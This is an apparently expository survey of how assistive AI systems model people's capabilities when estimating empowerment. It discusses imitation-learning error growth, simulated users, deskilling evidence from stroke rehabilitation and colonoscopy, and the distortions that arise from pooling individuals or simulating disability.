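The borrowed stairlift takes the resident upstairs, where they haven't been for ten years, so an assistant with a year of records has no examples of what they do there. If its capability model is a neural network trained on those records, the network will still give a probability for every action the resident might take upstairs, but the records don't support those probabilities.

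### Imitating a person

The simplest way to train such a network is behaviour cloning. Researchers record what people do in each situation, then adjust the network until it predicts their actions well. The penalty for each recorded step is

$$-\log_2 \hat{P}(a \mid s)$$

where $\hat{P}(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action the person actually took. This is the model's surprise, in bits. If the model gave the action a probability of one half, the surprise is 1 bit, and if it was certain of the action, the surprise is zero. Situations that never occur in the records add no penalty, so training doesn't correct the network's predictions for them.

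This causes trouble when an estimator uses the network to simulate a whole run of behaviour. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that an imitator's own actions determine which situations it meets next. One wrong step can lead somewhere unfamiliar, where the next step is more likely to be wrong too. Suppose a model of a cook makes a mistake at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps in familiar situations and, in the worst case, gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over a run of $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

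$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

where the approximation holds as long as $\varepsilon T$ is small. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the exact sum gives about half a wrong step in a run of 10 and 37 in a run of 100. If each mistake affected only its own step, the figures would be 0.1 and 1. Ross and Bagnell's general bound also grows with the square of the length of the run.

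People can recover from mistakes while cooking, such as by picking up a dropped onion. Records of competent cooking contain few such mistakes, so a model trained to imitate those records may never learn to recover from them. Simulations with that model would then underestimate what a real cook can achieve.

Continuous actions, such as hand movements, are harder to imitate than separate ones, such as button presses. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarises research in which errors with separate actions were fairly benign, and in which a different training penalty could remove the harmful effect of long runs. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors with continuous actions can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and that even infinitely long demonstrations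 don't help. These are worst-case results, but they are a reason to trust a simulation of a person moving a joystick less than a simulation of a person choosing from a menu.

An assistant can stop errors from building up by predicting one step at a time and restarting from what the person actually did. But empowerment depends on later states, so estimating it requires predicting more than one step ahead. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proposes instead collecting new examples in the situations the imitator gets itself into, with an expert supplying the right action. The method worked in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. To use it for a model of the resident, the assistant would have to ask the resident what they would do upstairs, and they may not know until they are there.

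The imitator can also decline to act. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops guarantees for an imitator that may abstain when its environment changes in any way. The imitator needs recordings from the new environment, but nobody has to label them with the right actions. A capability model that could abstain would mark the upper floor as unknown instead of giving an unfounded estimate.

### How help creates unfamiliar situations

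An assistant that maximises an estimate of a person's empowerment tends to choose options whose estimates are too high, even if the model has no overall bias. The overestimate tends to be larger where data is scarce, because the model's errors are larger there. Suppose the assistant could rearrange a kitchen in ten new ways, each of which would actually give the cook 2 bits of empowerment. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a bit. The assistant will choose the arrangement with the highest estimate, which will be about 0.77 bits too high on average. For ten familiar arrangements with errors a fifth as large, the excess would be only 0.15 bits.

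Helping a person also changes the behaviour that the model is meant to predict. Suppose a resident fetches their own glasses every morning. The assistant learns this and starts bringing the glasses, so the resident stops fetching them. If the assistant retrains its model on recent records, the model will predict that the resident never fetches their glasses, as it would for someone who couldn't. The resident may not have lost any ability (lasting changes in skill are a separate problem).

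### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether even a crude imitation model is better than assuming that people behave like the assistant. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, the cooking game in which Myers and colleagues later tested effective empowerment. At the time, researchers often trained game-playing programs by having them play copies of themselves, which had worked well in competitive games such as Go. A program that overestimates its opponent only benefits when the opponent plays worse, but overestimating a partner in a cooperative game can lower the shared score. In an example Carroll and colleagues give, a program chooses a move that would earn 8 points if its partner helped, but the partner makes a mistake and they earn 1 point, the worst possible result.

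The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half the games to train an imitation model, then trained a partner by trial and error to cook with that model. In the first tests, they used a second imitation model, trained on the other half, in place of people. Partners trained with copies of themselves did very well with each other but much worse with this second model. The partner trained with the first imitation model did considerably better with it.

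The result also held for real people, though less strongly. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one of three partners. One partner had trained with copies of itself, one with a varied population of programs and one with the imitation model. The partner trained with the imitation model earned significantly more points overall than either of the others. It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two partners in the remaining kitchens.

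The failures are consistent with the other partners never having encountered human habits. In one kitchen with two pots, the partner trained with copies of itself used only the top pot. When the person filled the bottom pot, the partner stood waiting for them to serve soup from the top one.

The imitation model sometimes repeated the same action indefinitely, such as walking into the other cook, so Carroll and colleagues made it act at random whenever it had been stuck for three steps. It also couldn't adapt, so it underestimated real people, who learned during a game which way their partner would walk and got out of the way. The researchers think this adaptation mostly helped the partners trained without human data, which would explain why the advantage was smaller with people.

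Using a wrong imitation model could also be worse than using none. The researchers built a planning program that assumed its partner would act exactly as the first imitation model predicted. The program got stuck in loops when they paired it with the second imitation model, which was trained on different games from the same group of players.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their main result but thought it unlikely. The imitation model behaves more erratically than a trained program, so a partner that practises with it sees more of the kitchen's possible situations, whether or not the model resembles people. *OvercookedV2* (2025) found evidence for a similar explanation. Most of the failures with new partners disappeared when training included situations that might arise with unknown partners. The original experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed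 that a realistic model of people matters, but it is still good evidence that unfamiliar situations cause failures. Both studies measured teamwork rather than empowerment.

### Empower: a language model in place of the programmer

Empower, the coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues built, uses language models as its model of the programmer. The assistant suggests code, which the programmer accepts or rejects before typing more. It is meant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

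To create a training example, the method cuts a finished program at a random point and asks how much of the rest the assistant should have suggested. A language model reads the text before the cut and calculates its surprise at the text that follows. Surprise adds up over tokens, the words or parts of words that language models process. The method keeps the longest continuation whose total surprise stays below a threshold $\eta$:

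$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{P}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\}$$

The continuation must therefore have a probability above $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the model gives each token a probability of 95%. The assistant then learns to suggest four tokens at $\eta = 0.32$ and 54 at $\eta = 4$. If the next token decides whether a list will be in ascending or descending order, and both are equally likely, that token adds 1 bit of surprise. The assistant stops before that token at $\eta = 0.32$, but can choose the order itself at $\eta = 4$.

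The connection to empowerment is an upper bound. The effective empowerment of typing one token is the information that the token carries about the later text, and this can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

$$I(\text{token};\, \text{later text}) \le H(\text{token})$$

A predictable token therefore carries little information, and the programmer loses little influence if the assistant types it. A surprising token may not matter much either. Choosing between two equally likely variable names adds 1 bit, just as choosing the order of the list does.

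Ellis and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by the language model's surprise at the token that appears in the program. If real programmers had written the text, this would be a cautious estimate, because the average surprise is

$$H(\text{programmer}) + D(\text{programmer}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

and the divergence $D$ is never negative. A poor model of the programmer would make the bound looser but, on average, still valid. However, a language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the training programs, one for each of 4,138 competition problems. The bound therefore applies to Gemma's choices. Real programmers may hesitate at points where Gemma always writes the same thing.

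Gemma also played the programmer in the main simulated tests, on 554 new problems. The table gives the results for assistants based on one small language model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Empower, η = 0.32 | 17.6% | 67.0% |
| Untrained | 6.4% | 38.3% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% |
| Trained to suggest the next 10 tokens | 6.2% | 26.8% |
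| Trained to suggest the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% |

Empower also solved the most problems with two other small models as the assistant. The original abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline, but the detailed results imply roughly 100%. The abstract Ellis and colleagues published in 2026 omits the 192% figure.

The acceptance rates depend heavily on which model simulates the programmer. In a repeat of the experiment, a larger Llama model accepted 31.7% of Empower's suggestions and 53.7% of those from the untrained assistant with a 10-token limit. Both simulated programmers had instructions to accept any suggestion that helped and introduced no bugs, even if it was minor.

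In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order:

| | Empower, η = 4 | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
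| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. At these rates, people accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so they preferred the one that gave them less code. They had already spent 25 minutes on the same problem, and probably had a clearer idea of what they wanted to write than a programmer starting a new task would. The study measured preferences and editing, but not how much influence people had over their programs, so the only calculation of empowerment in this work is the bound used to select the training text.

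The simulations used $\eta = 0.32$, which requires a continuation to be at least 80% likely. People in a pilot study tended to prefer $\eta = 4$, which allows continuations with a probability as low as about 6%, and the full study used that value. A threshold used with a simulated programmer may therefore not suit people. The difference doesn't show that people are more predictable than Gemma, because the pilot measured preference and the simulations measured solved problems.

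One plausible reason for the difference is that the simulated programmer couldn't change code once it was in the program, so a wrong guess that it accepted was permanent. People could accept a long suggestion and delete the wrong part. The simulation therefore underestimated their ability to edit, which would favour a low threshold. It also overestimated how often they would accept suggestions. The acceptance rate was 67% in the simulation and 8% among people, though these rates aren't directly comparable because the thresholds, problems and ways of showing suggestions all differed.

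### Simulated users

Developers also use language models as stand-ins for people in conversation. In 2026, researchers tested several of these simulated users, measuring preference, task success and resemblance to people. They did not measure empowerment. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model, further trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

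They then asked 283 people to write something, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with the help of two assistants at a time. At each turn, people chose the response they preferred:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with learned user vs. starting point | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with learned user vs. trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
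| Trained with role-player vs. starting point | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Training with the role-player thus brought people no detectable benefit, although it had looked successful in simulation. AI judges gave the assistant 68.5 out of 100 for its conversations with the role-player before this training and 88.5 afterwards, but the trained assistant scored only 72.9 with the learned user. The assistant trained with the learned user scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the learned user.

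On a separate benchmark of real requests, a larger language model improved the learned user but didn't make the role-player more useful for training. The two training methods didn't differ significantly on the benchmark's maths and coding requests, so the results with writers may not apply to an assistant like Empower.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same AI agent. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

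Only some of the differences amount to overestimating users:

| Behaviour | People | One simulator | What the difference implies about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) | Overestimation: has every detail to hand |
| Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) | Probably overestimation: knows the facts |
| Messages that change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | Probably overestimation: readily tries something else |
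| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | Underestimation: unsure even when the task is clear |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | A difference in manner, not ability |

The simulators were also less likely than real people to complain when something went wrong, so they may overestimate people's patience and underestimate their ability to get a wrong decision reversed.

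The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. If we treat each task as a possible goal and assume the same success rate for all of them, replacing the people with the simulator that gave the highest rate raises estimated goal-attainment power by 0.58 bits (with ζ = 2). This calculation uses the benchmark's automatic definition of success, but people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures.

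UserLM-8B was trained on real users' chatbot messages, much like the simulated user that worked best for Suh and colleagues, but it scored 62.0 for resemblance, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. Zhou and colleagues think it couldn't follow the complicated instructions in these tasks. A model trained on people's open-ended chats may also not have learned how they behave as airline customers. Zhou and colleagues tried adding a description of the known differences to a simulator's instructions, but in a small test this lowered its resemblance score from 70.9 to 64.6, because some behaviours became more realistic while others became less so.

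### Attempts at repair

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a simulator on human conversations and on people's accounts of why they sent each message. They also rewarded it for 13 troublesome behaviours they had found in real conversations, such as keeping a requirement secret, gradually asking for more, or not answering a question. These rewards address overestimation directly, but they could also produce simulated users who are more difficult than real ones.

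Phan and colleagues report that their agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users on the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, and with 82.4–84.4% of users played by leading language models. When small models without special training played the users, the rate fell below 50%, so simulated users can also be harder to help than real ones. Zhou and colleagues also found a rate of 63.6% with real users, but they used an older agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, a better agent could explain part of the gap between real users and those played by leading models.

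Agents trained with MIMESIS as the simulated user scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The tests covered eight environments, including three that the agents had not trained in. The MIMESIS-trained agents did better with all nine simulated users in the test, none of which they had trained with. But the test included no real people, and the experiment by Suh and colleagues shows that gains with simulated users don't always carry over to real people.

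*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a customer simulator by comparing whole conversations instead of single replies. The simulator estimates the customer's interest at each turn, and training rewards it for following the same rise and fall of interest as a real customer, even at a different pace. The data came from customer-service chats in which customers who left their contact details were considered likely to buy. Real customers left their details 51.24% of the time, while general language models playing them did so between 5.8% and 79.7% of the time, depending on the model. TRACER was better than any of the alternatives at predicting who would leave their details, and people reading its conversations could barely tell them from real ones.

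Leaving contact details depends more on willingness than ability, so an assistant couldn't learn what customers can do from a simulator that matches this rate. The simulator was also trained and tested with a fixed customer-service assistant, so it could be less accurate with one that behaves differently. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, which matters because an assistant changes as it trains and the simulated user has to stay realistic throughout. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had suggested repeatedly recording how people use the current version of the assistant and retraining the model of them on that data.

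## People who gain or lose skill

Retraining a capability model on new records updates it after a person has changed, but it doesn't help the assistant predict how its help will change them. Suppose a control opens either of two gates, and a novice gets the gate they want half the time. The control gives them 0 bits of empowerment, because which gate opens has nothing to do with which one they aimed for. After practice they get it right 90% of the time, and the control gives them $1 - H(0.1)$, or about 0.53 bits.

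An assistant that fixes the person's accuracy at 50% calculates no loss from operating the gates itself and no gain from letting the person try, so it takes over if doing so brings any benefit. The person then never practises and remains a novice, so nothing the assistant observes later contradicts its model. Goal-attainment power has the same problem. With ζ = 2, practice would raise it from −1 bit to 0.70 bits, but a fixed model leaves it at −1 bit.

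### Skill as part of the state

The assistant can avoid this trap if its model treats skill as part of the state of the world, which its actions can change. For the gates, the state would include the person's accuracy $p$, with a rule for how it changes from one day to the next:

$$p_{t+1} = \begin{cases} p_t + 0.1\,(0.9 - p_t) & \text{if the person practises} \\ p_t - 0.02\,(p_t - 0.5) & \text{if they don't} \end{cases}$$

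Each day of practice closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 90%, and without practice the person slowly returns to guessing. These rates are illustrative. A designer could instead model skill as a parameter β that rises with practice, or assume that the person plans further ahead with practice.

Suppose that when the assistant operates the gates, the person is free to do something else that gives them 0.2 bits a day. The assistant adds up the person's daily bits over its own planning horizon:

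| Assistant's horizon | Assistant operates the gates | Novice practises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2.0 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 20 days | 4.0 bits | 3.8 bits |
| 30 days | 6.0 bits | 8.1 bits |

Letting the person practice is better than taking over if the assistant looks at least 22 days ahead. An assistant that looks only 14 days ahead and replans every morning will take over each time, so the person will still be a novice after a year. The best action also depends on the person's current skill. Someone who is already 80% accurate gets 0.28 bits from the control, so even an assistant that looks one day ahead should leave the control to them.

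When a person stops using a control, their capacity falls proportionally more than their accuracy. If they start at 90% accuracy, after 34 days their accuracy falls to 70% and their capacity falls from 0.53 to 0.12 bits.

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 theory allows for changes in skill. People's behaviour can depend on the assistant's earlier actions, because those shaped the current state, and a discount parameter sets how much the assistant values people's power in the distant future. Heitzig and Potham expect that their power-maximising assistant would teach people useful skills, but they call this an intuition and neither prove nor test it. The gate example suggests that whether the assistant would teach depends on the discount parameter.

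A long horizon isn't always enough, either. If the person can tell a perfectly reliable assistant which gate to open, they have 1 bit without any skill, so learning adds nothing. Heitzig and Potham say that reducing people's dependence on the assistant would need an extra adjustment, such as making it assume a small risk that it will start acting at random or even against people's power. The risk may have to be substantial to make a difference. If the assistant expected to be out of order one day in a hundred, a skilled person's 0.53 bits would add only about 0.005 bits a day on average. The assistant's incentive to help the person learn would be stronger if the designer gave extra weight to the times when people have least power, which the theory also allows.

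### Steering learners towards what they can learn

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, built a shared-control method that balances good performance now against learning. For each state, it estimates how much better the person would do with help than alone:

$$\phi(s) \approx \mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid s, \text{with help}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid s, \text{alone}]$$

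The method rescales this difference to between 0 and 1 and treats it as the state's "learnability". The score is low if the person already does well alone, or if the task is too hard for them even with help. The planner compares several courses of action and starts on the one with the best mix of learnability and task reward. In learnable states, it also reduces the machine's share of control from $\alpha$ to $\alpha(1-\phi)$, so that learners can tell which results come from their own actions.

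In Lunar Lander, simulated learners trained this way for 300 attempts landed unaided more often than learners trained with other kinds of help or none. The researchers then tested 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half drove a racing circuit and half practised parallel parking. Within each half, one group practised with the new method, one with ordinary shared control in which the machine supplied 80% of the input, and one alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practice.

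On the racing circuit, lap times improved about five times as much with the new method as with ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions while practising. Their smoothness and similarity to an expert driver also improved significantly less than those of people who used the new method. In parking, the new method helped most clearly when people started from an angle they hadn't practised. They improved over seven times as much there as with ordinary shared control. Ordinary shared control was the safest way to practise parking.

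The results are encouraging, but the groups had only about ten people each and the experiment lasted only an hour. It measured how novices learn, not whether they keep a skill over months of assistance, and it didn't measure empowerment. The learnability scores also came from other novices' driving and stayed fixed during the session, so the method didn't adapt to each learner.

Another problem is that the score measures how much help improves performance, not how much the person learns. If someone succeeds 10% of the time alone and 90% with help, the difference is large whether they need practice or have a tremor that practice won't change. An assistant could keep steering the person with the tremor towards a manoeuvre they will never manage alone. To avoid this, it would need to check whether the difference shrinks with practice.

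### When the machine supplies the effort

People can also respond to help within minutes, long before their skill changes. Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, studied people with weakness in one arm after a stroke, who followed a moving target with that arm while a robot helped support the arm. The 13 people in the analysis carried about half the arm's weight, and the robot carried the rest. When they also had to watch for symbols on the screen, their effort halved and their vertical error doubled. A beep that sped up as the error grew brought both almost back to normal, so the distraction had reduced their effort rather than their ability.

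Rehabilitation researchers call this reduction in effort slacking. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* (Casadio, Tamagnone and colleagues, 2013) reviews the influential explanation that the nervous system tries to keep both errors and effort small. If a robot prevents the errors, the person can put in less effort.

We can see why this matters for the robot's design by simplifying the explanation. Let $h$ and $r$ be the shares of the arm's weight that the person and the robot carry, and let $e = 1 - h - r$ be the part that neither carries. After each repetition, both respond to the error, but both also reduce their force a little:

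$$h_{t+1} = (1-a)h_t + b\,e_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = (1-c)\,r_t + b\,e_t$$

The shares settle where $ah = be$ and $cr = be$, so $h/r = c/a$. If the person reduces their force by 5% each time and $b$ is 0.5, the result depends on how fast the robot reduces its own:

| Robot's reduction per repetition | Person carries | Robot carries | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 48% | 48% | 5% |
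| 15% | 70% | 23% | 7% |

A robot that only corrects errors ends up doing all the work. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (2009) describes stroke patients who let such a robot do most of the lifting. When the researchers added a "forgetting" term, which made the robot reduce its force whenever errors were small, patients put in more effort and their errors increased only slightly. Adding this term is one version of assist-as-needed control, which gives people only the help they need to complete a movement.

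An assistant that mistook slacking for inability would record the person's arm as weak and add more support, and the person would then do even less.

Whether slacking harms recovery is less certain. Casadio and colleagues describe a model fitted to nine people with long-standing weakness after a stroke, who trained with a robot for ten sessions. In the model, which works much like the rule for the gates, voluntary control on the next attempt depends on how much the person retains, how well they are performing and how much the robot helps. The retention rate accurately predicted how their clinical scores changed in the three months after training ended. More assistance reduced later voluntary control, but the effect was significant only in the few people with the mildest impairments.

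In another model from their review, a period of disuse can have lasting effects. The simulated patients choose which arm to use based on how well each has worked before. If they use the weak arm often enough, it keeps improving and they keep choosing it. Below some threshold of use, they choose it less and less and lose what they had regained. An assistant that briefly did a little too much could therefore push someone below the threshold, and their skill might not recover when the help stopped. Casadio and colleagues report that observations from one rehabilitation trial were consistent with such a threshold.

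Trials comparing different kinds of assistance have had mixed results. Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, pooled nine randomised trials with 272 stroke survivors. The groups in each trial trained similarly but differed in whether, how much or how the robot helped. In one trial of 38 people, arm function improved by 4 points on a 66-point scale with assist-as-needed control and by 2 points with constant guidance. In another trial of 30 people, those who got enough help to succeed 82% of the time improved about as much as those who succeeded 55% of the time.

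The pooled result favoured the assisted or more responsive condition by 0.43 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.86, and the researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as low. They also excluded trials in which the groups seemed to differ in effort, such as comparisons of active and passive training, so the result can't show whether assistance does harm by reducing effort. The trials measured impairment rather than empowerment.

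### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Experienced professionals may also do worse without help once they are used to having it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the tool, 795 in the three months before it arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

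This was an observational study, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the two groups could have differed in other ways. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to a day without AI.

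Detection with the AI tool was also 25.3%, lower than the rate without it three months earlier, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered both later rates. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI because using it had made the doctors worse when they worked without it.

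Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI tool, while they used it and after they stopped. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
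|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after they used the AI tool. The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but there was no clear evidence of lasting improvement. Some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and they would probably have improved over the study's many months anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the interval is still compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

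The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors, like the distracted stroke patients, may have been paying less attention rather than losing skill.

A capability model would therefore need to track effort, which can change within minutes, separately from skill, which changes over weeks or months. An assistant could tell them apart by withdrawing its help, where this is safe, and seeing how quickly the person's performance recovers. Neither study measured empowerment, and each concerns a single task, so an assistant can't derive a general rate of skill loss from them.

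### Skills not worth keeping

An assistant shouldn't try to preserve every skill. Srivastava and colleagues give two reasons to preserve a skill: it may be the point of the activity, as in racing or rehabilitation, or the person may have to take over when the machine fails. For many skills, neither reason applies. For example, few people with a washing machine want to stay good at washing sheets by hand.

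Practice also takes time away from other things. Under the rule for the gates, keeping accuracy at 80% requires practice on about three days in eight. If a person can practise only one such skill a day, they can keep two at that level but not three. An assistant that calculated the benefit of each skill separately might recommend practising all of them.

Some people don't want lessons. In the gate example, an assistant with a 30-day horizon would make the novice practise, even though for the first ten days the novice would get less than the 0.2 bits a day they could have had. The calculation doesn't include how tedious or embarrassing the novice finds practising. Goal-attainment power could account for some of this if the goals included getting through the gate by noon, but the designer would have to think of including such goals.

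A simpler solution is to let the person choose. The assistant could offer to open the gate or to teach them how, and explain that they may not learn if it always opens the gate. It should also ask how long they expect to need the skill, because that may be much shorter than its own horizon. For example, a tenant who is moving out in two weeks has little reason to practise opening the gates.

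## Individual differences and disability

One person rarely produces enough records to train a model, so designers often fit a single capability model to many people and use it for all of them. The empowerment estimated with such a model can be lower than the true empowerment of every person in the group.

Suppose two people each steer a wheelchair with a left-right switch. One person's chair turns left when the switch is pushed left. The other person has reversed the controls, as some people do in video games. Both can always turn the way they want, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. Suppose an assistant pools their records without noting who was steering. In the pooled records, a push in either direction turns the chair left half the time and right half the time, so the pooled model gives 0 bits. Unlike the person with the two unmarked lamp switches, both users know how their own switch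 works, and only the assistant's model lacks that information.

### Pooled people and average people

Write $P_i(s \mid a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $s$ when person $i$ acts, $w_i$ for that person's share of the records, and $C$ for channel capacity. The pooled model is the weighted average of the individual ones, and

$$C\Big(\sum_i w_i P_i\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\, C(P_i)$$

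Mathematicians describe this by saying that capacity is convex in the channel. To see why it holds, suppose everyone picks actions with the same probabilities, and let $N$ be the person who acted. An observer who knows $N$ learns at least as much about the action as one who sees only the outcome:

$$I(A;S) \;\le\; I(A;S \mid N) \;=\; \sum_i w_i\, I_i(A;S) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\, C(P_i)$$

Here $I_i$ is the mutual information for person $i$. This is true for any way of picking actions, including the one that maximises the left side.

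Pooling distorts the estimate less when most people are alike. If nine users in ten have the usual setup, the pooled estimate for the wheelchair switch is 0.53 bits, which is still only about half of each user's actual empowerment. The designer could avoid the problem by recording which way people wanted to turn instead of which way they pushed.

That remedy doesn't help when people differ in what they can reach. Suppose a kitchen has four shelves. One resident uses a wheelchair and can reach only the lower two, and another can't bend and can reach only the upper two. Each can take something from either of two shelves or take nothing, so each has an empowerment of 1.58 bits. In the pooled model, an attempt at any shelf succeeds half the time, so the estimate is 1 bit. The assistant would also have no preference about where to put the mugs, although every shelf is out of reach for one of the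 residents.

A designer could instead assume that everyone has average skill, which overrates some people and underrates others. On the panel of eight small controls, someone who slips 10% of the time has 2.25 bits of empowerment, and someone who slips 50% of the time has 0.60. A model that uses the average slip rate of 30% gives both people 1.28 bits. That is close to their true average of 1.42, so a check of the group average would show little error. But the assistant would install eight controls for both people, when the one who slips 50% of the time would be better off with two.

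Assuming that everyone has the group's average slip rate is the same as pooling, so the resulting estimate can't exceed the group's true average. An estimate based on the average of another skill measure, such as β, can exceed it. If one person has β = 2 and another has β = 4, a menu of six options gives them 1.09 and 2.33 bits of goal-attainment power (with ζ = 2), or 1.71 on average, but an assistant that assumed β = 3 for both would estimate 1.94. It would offer each of them 19 options, and each would lose about 0.4 bits compared with their own best menu.

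### Disability in simulators

Robots that feed, wash or dress people often learn in simulation, partly because, as Farhadi and colleagues note, it can be difficult to recruit patients for trials. The simulated person then serves as the robot's capability model. Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, built a widely used simulator of this kind, with male and female bodies whose size, weight and joint limits match the 50th percentile. To represent disability, it takes something away from these bodies. A person with a tremor who tries to hold a joint at angle $\bar q$ is at

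$$q_t = \bar q + \epsilon\,(-1)^t$$

at step $t$, where the simulator draws $\epsilon$ from between 0 and 20 degrees when it creates the person. For weakness, it multiplies the maximum torque of each joint by a factor between 0.25 and 1. For limited range of movement, it multiplies the joint limits by a factor between 0.5 and 1. Each simulated person gets one of these limitations at random.

Nobody in this population has both a tremor and weak muscles, and nobody loses more than half their range, so people who can't move an arm at all are left out. The tremor is also perfectly regular. It would barely reduce empowerment if empowerment were calculated exactly, because each intended position still leads to one certain position at each step. Real tremor varies in size and timing, which makes outcomes less certain.

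The median body caused trouble even for people without disabilities. Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020), in *Assistive VR Gym*, let eight able-bodied people aged 19 to 24 receive help from the simulated robots through a virtual reality headset. The tasks were feeding, drinking, scratching an itch and washing an arm. The table gives average success rates for two robots:

| Robot | Simulated people, trained on median bodies | Real people, trained on median bodies | Real people, trained on varied bodies |
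|---|---|---|---|
| PR2 | 46% | 50% | 55% |
| Jaco | 46% | 16% | 37% |

The main causes were that real people differed in height and bent at the waist, so the researchers trained new controllers on bodies with torso heights that varied by up to 20 cm and waists that could start at different angles. The old and new controllers did about equally well in simulation, so testing in simulation would not have revealed the problem. The new training didn't fix everything. No washing attempt met the researchers' standard with either set of controllers, and Jaco's success at feeding fell from 63% to 45% with the new ones.

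*RCareWorld* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022) instead models six individuals, using clinical data from people with conditions such as cerebral palsy, stroke and spinal cord injury. Each simulated person has two ranges of movement: the active range, which they can manage unaided, and the passive range, which a joint allows when someone else moves it. A robot assistant needs the active range to estimate what the person can do alone, and the passive range to estimate what they can do when it lifts their arm. The data on muscle strength are less precise because they come from therapists' subjective grades.

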